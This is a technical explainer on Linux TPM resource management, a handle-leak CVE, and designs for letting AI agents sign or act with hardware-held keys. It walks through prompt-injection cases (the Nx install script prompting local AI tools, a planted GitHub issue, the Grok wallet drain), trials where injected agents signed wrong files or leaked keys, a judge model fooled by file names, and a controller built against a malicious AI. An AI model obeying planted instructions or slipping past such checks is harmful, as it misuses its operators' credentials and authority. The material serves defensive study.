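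The program needs at most two slots at once. If it talked directly to a three-slot chip and skipped both flushes, the first request would leave two objects loaded. The second request could load the SRK into the last slot, but the release key wouldn't fit.

### How programs share the chip

A resource manager lets each program use the TPM as if no other program were using it, by moving objects in and out of the chip as needed. Arthur and Challener compare this to swapping memory pages to disk. The TPM encrypts each saved object, called a context, with a key that never leaves the chip, so the copies are safer than ordinary swap.

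The Linux kernel has a built-in resource manager, which handles each command in four steps:

1. It loads the program's saved objects and sessions into the TPM.
2. The program knows its objects by virtual handles, the first of which is 0x80FFFFFF. The manager replaces these with the real handles and sends the command.
3. It replaces any real object handle in the reply with a virtual one.
4. It saves the objects and flushes them from the TPM, then saves the sessions without flushing them.

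The TPM should therefore hold none of the program's objects between commands. The manager still limits each program to a small table of objects, because they must all fit in the TPM at once. If a program exceeds the limit, the manager flushes the new object, writes "out of slots" to the kernel log and returns an out-of-memory error. The cause is that the program has loaded too many objects, not a fault in the TPM.

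Linux offers both direct and managed access to the TPM, through two device files:

| | /dev/tpm0 | /dev/tpmrm0 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Direct | Through the resource manager |
| Programs that can open it at once | One | Many |
| Handles | Real | Virtual |
| Objects a program can list | All objects loaded in the chip | Only its own |
| If a program exits without flushing | Its objects stay loaded | The kernel cleans up, unless a command has failed on an unpatched kernel |
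| Best use | Finding and clearing faults | Everyday signing |

An agent's account should be able to reach the TPM only through /dev/tpmrm0, the kernel's resource-managed device. The resource manager doesn't restrict who can use a key, since any program that can read the key's blob and meet the key's conditions can load its own copy.

Sakkinen and Tricca describe tpm2-abrmd, a separate program that does the same job on kernels before 4.12. They also mention a prototype that capped how much of the TPM each connection could use. The kernel's manager could not set such policies at the time.

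### A handle leak on Meta's servers

McDowell (2024), in *[RFC] [PATCH] tpm*, reported in August that TPM commands on Meta's machines sometimes timed out and left transient handles behind. McDowell had not yet found the cause. The timeouts were infrequent, but there were enough across Meta's fleet to make the leak noticeable.

The fault was in how the resource manager handled failed commands. It loaded the program's objects into the TPM before sending a command, then saved and flushed them when a reply arrived. If the command timed out, it returned an error without saving or flushing them, so they stayed in the TPM. If the program then closed the device without sending another command, the kernel ended the program's sessions and deleted its own records of the objects, but left the objects in the chip with no program responsible for removing them.

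McDowell's first fix was two lines long and flushed the objects whenever a command failed to go through. A second version added three lines to check that the manager had a record to work from. Jarkko Sakkinen, who had helped write the original feature, reviewed the fix, called the bug minor and scheduled the fix for Linux 6.12.

The flaw later received the number CVE-2024-49851. MITRE's *CVE-2024-49851* (2024) lists every kernel since 4.12 as affected until these releases:

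| Kernel series | First release with the fix |
|---|---|
| 5.4 | 5.4.285 |
| 5.10 | 5.10.227 |
| 5.15 | 5.15.168 |
| 6.1 | 6.1.113 |
| 6.6 | 6.6.54 |
| 6.10 | 6.10.13 |
| 6.11 | 6.11.2 |
| 6.12 and later | All releases |

Linux distributions number their packages differently, so an operator should also check the distributor's own list. Debian's *CVE-2024-49851*, for example, lists the standard kernel in Debian 11 as still vulnerable and the one in its security updates as fixed.

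### Full slots and leftover keys

A leaked object takes up a slot, and after enough leaks nobody can load a key. It might also give another program access to a key that it couldn't otherwise use. When proposing an earlier fix for failed commands, Sakkinen (2019), in *[PATCH v10 08/17] tpm*, wrote that objects could leak to other programs if the permissions on /dev/tpm0 were too loose, which they usually aren't, but that /dev/tpmrm0 raised no new security concern. The resource manager won't translate a virtual handle into one that belongs to nobody.

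A release key left loaded in the TPM gives an attacker limited extra access. A program that finds the key through /dev/tpm0 must still meet the key's conditions to sign with it, and a program that can read the key's blob on disk could have loaded the key anyway. The leftover key helps an attacker most when it has an empty password and the attacker can open the raw device but can't read the blob.

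Red Hat's *CVE-2024-49851* rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality. It also lists a score of 5.5 from the US government's database, with no impact on confidentiality. Both ratings include a high impact on availability. The lower score seems closer to the practical risk, since Red Hat's description mentions only that the TPM may become unavailable. Red Hat's workaround is to disable the TPM driver, which wouldn't help an agent that needs the TPM to sign.

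### How failed requests exhaust a three-slot chip

Suppose a build service runs on an unpatched kernel with a three-slot TPM. For each request, it opens /dev/tpmrm0, follows the five steps above and closes the device. If the signing command times out, the service closes the device immediately. It has flushed the SRK by then, so each timeout leaves one object, the release key, behind.

| Request | Result | Slots lost so far | Slots free |
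|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signs | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | Times out while signing | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Signs, using both free slots | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Times out while signing | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Loads the SRK but can't load the release key | 2 | 1 |

At request 5 the TPM returns error 0x902, meaning it has no memory for another object. Common tools show this as "out of memory for object contexts". Requests 2 and 4 caused the problem, but an operator might blame request 5 or think the server is short of RAM. Every later request fails the same way, and so does any other program that needs two slots.

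Some machines start with fewer free TPM slots. A message in the kernel developers' thread *add handling for global session exhaustion* describes an Intel system whose TPM had three slots. Only two were free after a measured launch, a boot method that uses the TPM to record what starts. On that machine, this service would stop working after a single timeout.

Restarting the build service doesn't help, because the lost objects no longer belong to it. A reboot clears them but also removes the evidence, so it is better to inspect the chip first. Reading it through /dev/tpm0 bypasses the resource manager, which shows each program only its own objects. The command `tpm2_getcap -T device:/dev/tpm0 handles-transient` lists the loaded handles, and in this example it would show two.

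If all programs use /dev/tpmrm0, the list should normally be empty, apart from anything the boot software loaded. The operator can remove one object by giving its handle to `tpm2_flushcontext`, again with the option that selects /dev/tpm0. The `--transient-object` option, documented in tpm2-tools' *tpm2_flushcontext*, removes all the objects. That is quicker but riskier if a program uses the raw device on purpose, because the program would lose its keys while running.

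Clearing the slots restores service only until commands time out again. A lasting fix requires updating the kernel and finding out why the commands time out. A script that counts transient handles every few minutes would catch the leak before signing fails.

### Session gaps and lockout

Sessions can also block a TPM even when it has free slots. The TPM numbers saved sessions in order so that it can reject old copies, but to save memory it stores only part of each number. If it stored only the last two digits, sessions 7 and 107 would look the same, so the TPM would have to return an error before the count reached 107 while session 7 was still saved. Real TPMs store more digits, but on a busy machine a program that saves a session and never returns to it can still cause this error.

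The error code is 0x901, a context gap. A Linux program may report only "Bad address", while the TPM's code appears in the kernel log. The remedy is to load the oldest session, which gets a new number when software saves it again, or to flush it if no program needs it. The tpm2-tools options `--loaded-session` and `--saved-session` flush all loaded and all saved sessions respectively, including those other programs are using.

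To prevent guessing, a TPM counts failed password attempts and, once they reach a limit, refuses even the correct password. This is called lockout, and it appears as error 0x921. The count covers the whole chip, so if one agent keeps retrying a password that has been changed, other programs' keys stop working too. A key that requires certain PCR values and no password still works.

Windows typically sets the TPM to allow 32 failures and lowers the count by one every ten minutes. A full count therefore takes 5 hours and 20 minutes to clear, though the chip accepts another attempt after the first ten minutes. An owner with the separate lockout password can reset the count immediately with `tpm2_dictionarylockout --clear-lockout`. The owner should stop the retrying program first, or it will soon reach the limit again.

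The owner can exempt a key from the failed-attempt count by setting the noDA attribute when creating it. This makes sense for an unattended service with a long random password, which is infeasible to guess. A key protected by a short PIN needs the limit on guesses.

Each of these errors calls for a different first step:

| What the operator sees | Likely cause | First step |
|---|---|---|
| 0x902 | No free object slot | List the transient handles through /dev/tpm0 |
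| "Out of slots" in the kernel log | One program has too many objects or sessions open | Make that program flush what it no longer needs |
| 0x903 | No room to load another session | Look for programs that leave sessions open |
| 0x901 | The oldest saved session is too far behind | Load or flush that session |
| 0x921 | Too many wrong passwords | Find and stop the program that is retrying |

### How many signatures a TPM can make

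Sambrook and Sovio timed their agent-signing system with an Infineon TPM and with a software emulator of an HSM. A request took about 350 milliseconds with the TPM and about 10 with the emulator. Nearly all of the difference came from the RSA-2048 signature, which took 341 milliseconds on the TPM and about one in software. The rest of the system added less than ten milliseconds in both cases.

A TPM handles one command at a time. If requests follow one another without a pause, the highest possible rate is

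1 / 0.35 s ≈ 2.9 signatures per second

Faster software would hardly help, because the chip alone takes 341 milliseconds per operation, which limits the rate to 2.93 operations per second. A P-256 key would probably be faster, but that curve is now under suspicion.

Three signatures a second is plenty for an agent that signs commits, documents or releases, which are the uses Sambrook and Sovio intend; they exclude signing a token for every request to a web service. A service with 50 requests a second would need at least 18 such TPMs. This chip would also be too slow for a controller that sends ten signed commands a second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each.

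The 350 milliseconds also assumes that the system is warm, with its connection to the TPM already open. The first signature after opening a connection took about 1,343 milliseconds. Sambrook and Sovio then ran several agents at once, each in its own process but sharing one TPM or one emulator:

| Agents at once | Emulator, average time | Emulator, requests per second | TPM, average time | TPM, requests per second | TPM, failed calls |
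|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 ms | 3.72 | 1.3 s | 0.44 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 | 61 ms | 13.51 | 6.0 s | 0.47 | 0 of 25 |
| 10 | 77 ms | 19.48 | 10.9 s | 0.20 | 1 of 50 |
| 20 | 169 ms | 19.45 | 31.1 s | 0.27 | 67 of 100 |

The TPM handled at most 0.47 requests a second, about a sixth of the theoretical ceiling. Part of the reason seems to be that these requests weren't warm. With one agent, the average times on both devices are close to the figures for a first signature, 1,343 milliseconds on the TPM and 44 on the emulator. At 1.3 seconds per request, the TPM could still handle 0.77 a second, so the measured rate probably also reflects other work, such as starting the agents and creating their keys.

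The waiting times look like those of a simple queue. If each request takes 1.3 seconds and 20 agents are always waiting, each waits about 26 seconds for its turn. The measured average was 31 seconds, but some agents waited far longer, and the slowest call took almost three minutes.

With 20 agents, the system reported most failures as expired tokens or exhausted quotas rather than TPM errors. An agent's permission to sign lasts 300 seconds, and each agent had five signatures to make. The queue was so slow that permissions expired before the agents had finished. An operator who saw an expired-token or quota error would probably check the permission settings before suspecting a slow chip. Sambrook and Sovio suggest longer-lasting permissions or fewer agents per TPM as workarounds, but note that their system still lacks a way to renew a permission or slow down incoming requests.

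The single failure at ten agents was a timeout while the TPM was creating a key. Key creation on the same chip timed out in roughly one of every 10 to 15 attempts. On a kernel without McDowell's fix, such a timeout could leave the parent key loaded if the program then closed the device. At that rate, a three-slot chip could run out of room after 20 to 30 new keys, so creating keys in advance is safer than creating one for each task.

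A slow TPM matters less if something else in the system is slower. Sambrook and Sovio's system can also use a second language model to check whether a signing request matches the user's instructions. With this check, a warm request took about 1.4 seconds with the TPM and 1.1 with the emulator. The check had its own queue because a single GPU ran the model. Even with the emulator, 20 agents together got only 0.76 signatures a second and waited an average of 24 seconds. The experiments did not test many agents using both the TPM and the check.

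For a team with one TPM and many agents, the simplest improvement is a single signing service that keeps its connection open and limits the number of waiting requests. The open connection avoids the slow first signature, and the limit lets the service turn agents away before their permissions expire. The service could also put the hashes of 1,000 files in one list and sign the list once, instead of spending nearly six minutes signing the files one by one at 350 milliseconds each. Customers' devices would then have to check each file against the signed list.

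## Letting an AI agent sign with a key it cannot read

A signing service can stop agents from copying a key in a TPM, but by itself it signs any hash they send. That is still better than common practice. In several large recent thefts, attackers copied credentials from disk or memory and used them elsewhere.

### How attackers get agents' credentials

Ganesan bases the Agent Authenticator, a proposed login system for agents, on five incidents or groups of incidents from 2025 and 2026. One involved Nx, a JavaScript build tool with about six million installs a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and those versions stayed available for four hours. An install script searched each developer's machine for access tokens, SSH keys and other secrets, then uploaded what it found to a public GitHub repository.

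GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) counted 2,349 distinct credentials in 1,079 of these repositories. GitGuardian and Ganesan both treat each repository as one machine. About half of the credentials still worked when GitGuardian checked. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed 82,901 more secrets.

The script also prompted AI tools on the victims' machines to help with the search. It tried this on 366 machines, but only 95 produced the requested file, apparently because many of the models refused. The refusals did little to protect the victims, since the script could read files without a model's help.

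In *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of how the attackers got in, Strumpflohner (2025) reports that one of the project's automated jobs inserted the title of each proposed code change into a shell command. The attackers proposed a change whose title contained commands, and the job ran them. From there they reached the token that Nx used to publish packages. As in prompt injection, a program treated a stranger's text as instructions, though no AI model took part in this step.

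The token worked from any machine, so the attackers could bypass Nx's release process. Nx noticed that the malicious versions lacked the signed record of origin that its process adds. But npm doesn't require that record, so people could still install those versions.

Shai-Hulud, a worm that first appeared in September 2025, automates this kind of theft. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes an August 2026 version that infected more than 400 npm packages. This version searches for over 300 credential patterns, including those for the AI tools Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. If it finds an npm token that can publish without a second login step, it adds itself to every package the victim can publish.

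At least two of Ganesan's five cases are demonstrations by researchers, not thefts. In one, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers planted a bug report in a public repository and asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look through the open reports. The agent followed the planted instructions, read the same user's private repositories and published what it found, including the user's salary. It never revealed the access token, but the token covered every repository the user could reach. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports the other, in which researchers used text in GitHub comments to hijack coding tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

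Readable secrets also often leak without an attack. Ganesan cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in configuration files for agents' MCP tools, and 2,117 of those still worked.

### What a non-exportable key changes, and what it doesn't

If the Nx victims' login keys had been in TPMs, the install script would have found only encrypted blobs that no other machine could load. The attackers would have had to stay on each machine and request signatures there, which is slower and easier to notice than using a copied token.

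An attacker who is already inside the build doesn't need to copy the key. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from SLSA, a project that sets security levels for software builds, describes how attackers published 84 malicious package files in May 2026 under the name of TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. TanStack's release process used a short-lived token instead of a permanent one. The attackers planted code in a cache that the release build later loaded. During the build, that code read the token from memory and published the packages.

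These packages carried genuine signed records of origin that named the correct repository and release workflow, so a customer who checked them would have found nothing wrong. Both builds had published packages despite ending in failure, which was the visible clue. SLSA estimates that an alert for this would have caught the attack within minutes.

With a non-exportable key, the planted code could still have requested signatures. This is a confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a component into using its authority on the attacker's behalf.

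A cryptocurrency theft in May 2026 shows the same problem with AI systems. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had a wallet managed by a service called Bankr, which carried out transfers requested by Grok's account on X. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first sent the wallet a membership token that enabled its full transfer powers. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok reportedly translated the message and tagged Bankr's bot in its public reply, which the bot treated as a command. Bankr signed a transfer worth about $174,000, though about 80% of the money later came back.

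OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) attributes the loss to weak wallet permissions and prompt controls. Nobody stole a private key, so storing the key more securely would not have prevented the loss.

### Five layers between the agent and the key

Sambrook and Sovio built a signing server to deal with this problem. The agent can ask the server for a signature but has no direct access to the key. Each request passes through five layers:

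1. **Registration.** The operator registers each agent in advance with a list of the tools it may use. An unregistered program can't open a session.
2. **Session.** Each conversation gets its own short session, with a limit on the number of signatures. The session also stores the user's exact request, which the agent can't change later.
3. **Fixed rules.** The server checks that the tool is on the agent's list and that the session still has signatures left. If the operator approved a particular file in advance, the server checks that this is the file. It also flags sessions in which the agent has fetched a web page.
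4. **Judgement.** A second language model compares the signing request with the user's request and can reject it. A person must also approve if the model is unsure, the rules flagged the session, or the operator approved no file in advance.
5. **Hardware.** The keystore signs, and the agent receives only the signature.

The researchers attacked the session layer directly 80 times, for example by replaying an old handshake or altering a session token, and every attempt failed. We can learn little about prompt injection from these tests, though, because an injected agent makes its requests through a valid session.

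### What happened in 144 attacks

In the main experiment, the researchers hid instructions in text that the agent read during its task. They took the wording from AgentDojo, a public set of prompt-injection tests, and ran 48 trials with each of three models: gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of the 144 attacks, 26 (18.1%) succeeded without the protective layers and none succeeded with them. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the protected success rate is 2.6%.

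The control condition matters more than the headline result because it shows that an agent can misuse a key it cannot read. In 108 of the unprotected trials, the private key was still in the keystore, where the agent could use it but not read it, and the researchers had switched off only the checks around it. The agent signed something it shouldn't have in 18 of these trials, or about 17%.

In the other 36 unprotected trials, the researchers tested key theft by replacing the keystore with an ordinary key file. The agent revealed the key in eight of them.

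| Attack | Where the key was without the layers | Successes without the layers | Successes with the layers | What stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different file from the one requested | In the keystore | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 | The file didn't match the approved one |
| Sign a planted file before starting the task | In the keystore | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 | The file didn't match the approved one |
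| Read out the private key | In an ordinary file | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 | There was no key file to read |

The keystore in these trials was a software emulator, and Sambrook and Sovio didn't repeat the attacks on their TPM. This probably doesn't affect the result, because the checks run before a request reaches the keystore and don't depend on which device the keystore uses.

The 18.1% doesn't estimate how often agents go wrong in practice, because the researchers told every model to follow all instructions without refusing. They did this to measure the layers instead of the models' caution. They also left out a fourth model, Minimax-M27, which followed only one of 48 injections. The three remaining models had different weaknesses. Qwen signed the wrong file in 11 of 24 trials but never revealed the key, while DeepSeek signed the wrong file in one of 24 trials and revealed the key in six of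 12. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that resists one attack will resist another.

In every protected trial, the operator had approved a specific file in advance, and the server rejects any other file by design. The zero result therefore shows that the check works and that none of these attacks got around it. It gives little evidence of how the server would hold up against an attacker who looks for a bug in it.

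The layers didn't interfere with ordinary work. The models completed all 20 of the legitimate tasks they attempted, half of them with the layers on. One model didn't attempt two of the email tasks, but it behaved the same way with the layers off.

### Approving a hash before the agent reads anything

To approve a file in advance, the operator computes its SHA-256 hash and registers it with the signing server. The agent can't call the registration command. The operator has to register the hash before the agent reads any outside text, so that nothing in that text can influence which file gets approved.

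Suppose an engineer registers a package whose hash begins with 3a9f. The agent later reads a bug report containing planted instructions and asks the server to sign a different package, whose hash begins with c014. The server compares the hashes and rejects the request in less than a millisecond, regardless of how persuasive the planted text was or what reason the agent gives.

The check also stopped attacks delivered through MCP tool descriptions, which the model reads and where a malicious server can hide instructions. Sambrook and Sovio wrote three such descriptions aimed at signing. Without the layers, the attacks succeeded in 17 of 18 trials with gpt-oss and DeepSeek, and in none of nine with Qwen. With an approved hash in place, they failed in all 27 trials.

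The approach can apply to more than files. Sambrook and Sovio suggest that an operator could fix the amount and recipient of a payment before an agent reads the invoice.

A matching hash shows only that the agent submitted the approved file, not that the file is safe. If someone had hashed TanStack's packages after the poisoned build, they would have approved the malware. The hash has to come from a build that neither the agent nor an outsider can influence.

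### When there is no hash to check

Often nobody can approve the file in advance because it doesn't exist yet. A user might ask an agent to fix a bug and commit the result, or to go through an inbox and sign whatever needs signing. In these cases the server holds the signing request until a person approves it or it times out.

Sambrook and Sovio tested the inbox task with 30 trials on each of two models. Without the layers, the attacks succeeded in 26 trials with one model and all 30 with the other. None succeeded when human approval was required, but no person was there to review the requests. In the attack trials, each request timed out, which counts as a refusal, and in the legitimate inbox task the test program approved requests automatically. The result shows that the server always waits for approval, but not whether a person would make the right decision.

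The language-model judge was meant to catch bad requests before they reached a person. In the inbox trials it approved all 264 signing requests it saw. The researchers then made it the only defence and varied the attack:

| What the user asked the agent to sign | What the attacker wanted signed | Successes without the judge | Successes with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| contract.txt | appendix_b.txt | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
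| contract.txt | contract_v2_final_approved.txt | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| No particular file | appendix_b.txt | 19 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The judge worked perfectly until the attacker chose a plausible file name, and then it blocked nothing. Sambrook and Sovio give the judge the tool's name, the file's name and size, and part of the file's hash. They withhold the contents because text planted in the file might sway the judge as it swayed the agent. The judge fails because it has to rely mainly on the file name, which the attacker can influence.

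Sambrook and Sovio conclude that no guarantee should depend on the judge, but they keep it because it rejects clumsy attacks without involving a person. An operator can remove it, which also makes signing faster.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's design gives more control to the services that agents log in to. It adapts the passkey, a key pair that a phone or computer creates for a single website. When someone logs in, the browser identifies the site to the device, so a fake site can't obtain a login for the real one. Passkeys need a human gesture each time, such as a fingerprint, so an agent can't use one on its own.

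In the proposed system, a separate background program called the authenticator keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, with one key for each service. The agent's runtime, the program that launches the agent and handles its network connections, reports to the authenticator which service the agent is connected to, and the model cannot change that report. If planted text leads the agent to a copy of the npm website, the runtime reports the copy's real address. The authenticator has no key for that address, so the login fails.

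This doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing a service it is allowed to use. Mandates are meant to limit that damage. A mandate is a statement of what the agent may do, which a person signs with an ordinary passkey. It might let the agent propose changes to two named repositories until Friday and publish one package, but only with fresh approval each time. An agent can pass part of its mandate to another agent, but the second agent can't receive wider powers or a later expiry date than the first.

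When an action needs fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary of it to the person's phone. The approval is a signature over that one action, so nobody can reuse it for another. The service itself checks the approval, the agent's signature and the mandate before it grants access.

Services can also set a minimum strength for the agent's key, using Ganesan's four assurance levels. For example, a package registry could require a hardware-held key and human approval for publishing, but accept a software key for reading. The authenticator converts each vendor's proof that a key is in hardware into one of the levels, so services don't have to parse every vendor's format.

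Finally, the authenticator keeps a signed record of every action it authorises or refuses. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so deleting an entry breaks the chain. Every login carries the latest hash, which gives the services a copy to compare with later. After a break-in, a company could use such a record to find the signatures an attacker had obtained, which it couldn't do with a TPM alone. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype keeps only an ordinary log, which an intruder could edit. Ganesan's record doesn't reliably cover actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file.

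As of November 2026, nobody had built or tested the full system. Ganesan predicts, based on reading the incident reports, that it would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two. The prediction for the Shai-Hulud worm also assumes that npm would refuse the old kind of publishing token. If a registry accepted both kinds, attackers would keep stealing tokens.

### Signing a release with each design

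Suppose an engineer has reviewed version 2.4 of a package, and a separate build server has produced the file. The agent only has to get the file signed and upload it. With Sambrook and Sovio's server, the engineer registers the file's hash, and the agent can then get the signature without interrupting anyone. With the Agent Authenticator, the engineer approves a request on their phone to publish version 2.4. This approval protects the contents of the package only if the request includes the file's hash. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could upload a different file under the same version number.

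Suppose a customer reports a bug in version 2.4. The agent reads the report, changes the code, builds version 2.5 and requests a signature. Nobody can register the new build's hash in advance, so both designs send the request to a person. Neither design can detect whether the change is a good fix or a back door.

| | Signing server | Agent Authenticator |
|---|---|---|
| Package known in advance | The server compares hashes and nobody has to approve | A person approves on a phone |
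| Package written by the agent | A person approves, unless the judge has already rejected the request | A person approves on a phone |
| Limits on a hijacked agent | Permitted tools, number of signatures and the approved hash, if there is one | Permitted services, actions and expiry date |
| Who enforces the limits | The company's own server | The authenticator and the registry |
| Evidence | Attack trials on a software emulator | None yet |

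The signing server seems better for the first release because nobody has to make a decision at the moment of signing. For the second release, the Agent Authenticator has an advantage because the registry can refuse a package that no human approved. With the signing server, customers see a valid signature whether or not anyone approved the package.

The company can also turn the second case into the first by splitting the job. The agent writes the fix in a session without signing rights. An engineer reviews the change, a clean server builds the package, and the engineer registers its hash. If the build is reproducible, a second server can build the same source independently, and a poisoned build will produce a different file. SLSA recommends such rebuilds as a complement to signed records. Once the hash is registered, signing requires no judgement, so an ordinary script could do it instead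 of an agent.

### Whether people read what they approve

After the first Shai-Hulud worm, the researcher Nicholas Weaver argued in Krebs on Security's *Self-Replicating Worm Hits 180+ Software* (2025) that registries should require explicit human consent for every publication. Nx now requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor.

Evidence suggests that people don't always review approval requests carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

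In a test reported by Anthropic and relayed by Hyrax, testers caught 143 of 1,053 deliberately dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual review with the classifier by default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The results also seem to conflict with the failure of Sambrook and Sovio's judge. This is probably because Anthropic's classifier assessed the commands themselves, whereas the judge had little more than a file name that an attacker could influence.

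Even a catch rate of 89% is too low to protect a release key, because an attacker can try again. If the attempts were independent, the chance of getting at least one of ten past the classifier would be

1 − 0.89^10 ≈ 69%

A company that depends on human approval should therefore ask for it rarely and show the person something worth reading. In the same Anthropic data, users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. One approval per release, shown next to the code changes, might get similar attention, but neither Ganesan nor Sambrook and Sovio tested this. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype doesn't limit how many requests reach a person, so an attacker could send harmless ones first to wear the approver down.

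### What the checks depend on

Both designs run their checks in software, and neither threat model covers an attacker who controls the operating system's kernel. Such an attacker couldn't copy the key from a TPM but could switch off the checks in Sambrook and Sovio's server, register a false hash or send requests straight to the TPM. Running the signing server on a separate machine, where the agent has no account, would remove much of this risk.

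A configuration mistake can have the same effect without any malware. Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, can sign commits by calling the keystore directly. If Git uses the same key as the agent, and the agent can run shell commands, the agent can obtain signatures that no layer has checked. Sambrook and Sovio therefore insist on separate keys for people and agents. An auditor can check for this mistake by logging in to the agent's account and trying to sign a file without going through the server.

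The Agent Authenticator accepts signature requests only from programs that it launched and their descendants. An administrator can defeat this check. A malicious install script that the agent runs would probably pass it too, since the script is one of those descendants. The mandate and the human approval would then be the only protection.

Approval on a separate phone still works against some of these attacks, because malware on the laptop can't produce the person's passkey signature. But if the malware took over the authenticator, it might send the phone a harmless summary with the hash of a harmful action. An ordinary passkey signs the hash without showing the action it represents, so the person might not notice the mismatch.

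Neither design can protect a token that a service must receive in readable form. For such services, Ganesan proposes that the authenticator obtain the token through a broker without passing it to the model. This protects against prompt injection, because the model can't reveal a string it never receives. But the token is still in some program's memory, where malware with enough privilege can read it, as happened with TanStack's token.

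Owners can reduce the damage by limiting what these tokens can do. The August 2026 worm could spread only with npm tokens that had publishing rights and skipped the second login step, so it could not have published with a token that lacked either property. Elastic Security Labs advises developers to avoid tokens that skip the step wherever possible. Owners also have to revoke stolen tokens quickly. GitHub deleted most of the repositories that held the Nx victims' secrets, but GitGuardian found that many of the secrets still worked because nobody had revoked them.

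## Using hardware-held keys to authorise physical actions

A command that has already opened a valve can't be withdrawn the way a wrongly signed package can. Some designs for AI-operated machinery therefore put a second computer, the controller, between the AI and the actuator. The controller checks each command the AI proposes and sends the actuator only those that pass. The AI has no account on the controller, which has its own root of trust, such as a TPM.

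### What the controller needs

The arrangement has five parts, and an owner can test each of them on a bench:

| Part | What it prevents | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified boot | Altered software starting on the controller | Change one byte of the checking program and restart |
| Signed rules | Rules that nobody approved | Install an edited rule file, then an old one with a valid signature |
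| Exclusive access to the actuator | Commands that skip the check | Send a command from another program, and from another device on the same wires |
| Counter or nonce | Reuse of a recorded command | Record a valid command and resend it |
| Safe state | The machine carrying on regardless after a check fails | Disconnect the AI in the middle of a movement |

Verified boot goes further than the TPM's measurements, which only record what started. According to *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each boot stage checks the signature of the next and starts it only if the check succeeds.

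A nonce is a random number sent by the receiver, like a key broker's challenge. Using one takes a round trip, so it suits rare events such as a change of operating mode. A counter needs no reply, so it works better for a steady stream of commands.

Exclusive access is simple if the actuator's only cable runs to the controller. In a car, many devices share the same wires, so the actuator needs another way to recognise the controller. It can ignore any message that lacks proof that the sender holds a key only the controller should have.

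### Governable AI

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) apply this arrangement to a self-driving car. They assume that the AI aims to cause a catastrophe, knows all the source code and can find every vulnerability. The AI runs on separate hardware and can send commands only to the controller, which connects to the sensors, steering, motors and brakes. The controller has a TPM and runs Linux and a program called the rule enforcement module.

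The module checks each command against the rules and the car's current state. One rule limits the steering angle according to speed. If the AI commands 30 degrees when the limit is 5, the module sends 5. Other rules can replace the command with a safe one or block it, and the module can also return an error so that the AI tries again.

People outside the car write and approve the rules. An official signs them on a terminal that has its own TPM, never goes online, and stays switched off between signings. The private key stays in a chip in the official's USB key. The rules can travel to the car over any channel, because the module checks the signature and version number before using them. A second terminal signs the module's own code in the same way.

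The design also allows M-of-N approval, in which any M of N authorised officials must sign a change to the rules. If three of five must sign, a thief needs three USB keys to change the rules, and the officials can lose two keys and still make updates.

Wang and colleagues built a prototype from existing Linux tools. In their tests, all run with the kernel itself working properly, Linux refused to run an altered version of the module or open an altered version of the rule file. It also stopped other programs from opening the actuator's device file. The published code recognises that file by name, so an attacker with administrator rights could probably create a second device file under another name and use that.

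### What the route-planning test measured

In a different experiment, GPT-4o-mini planned routes on small grid maps where some squares were not road. For each map size, the researchers generated ten random maps and tested the model ten times on each.

| Map size | Success, AI alone | Success, AI with the rule module |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5×5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7×7 | 10% | 100% |

When the model proposed a move off the road, the module rejected it and returned a description of the violation, and the model tried again until it proposed a legal move. The experiment therefore measured rule checking with retries. An ordinary script with no TPM or signatures would presumably have produced the same improvement, and nobody attacked the hardware. Wang and colleagues don't say how many retries the model needed, which would matter on a road because the car keeps moving during each retry.

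### What the proof of safety assumes

Wang and colleagues also offer a formal proof that the AI can't cause an unacceptable command. It has three main steps:

1. The controller loads a module only if its hash matches the one the developers signed, so the loaded module is the intended one.
2. The module checks the rules in the same way, so the loaded rules are the approved ones.
3. Humans can write a set of rules, q, that makes every command safe in every state.

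In symbols, the third step says that for every command c and state s,

rectify(c, q, s) ∈ AcceptableCommand(s)

where rectify is the module's correction of the command. It follows that whatever the AI sends, the module's output is acceptable.

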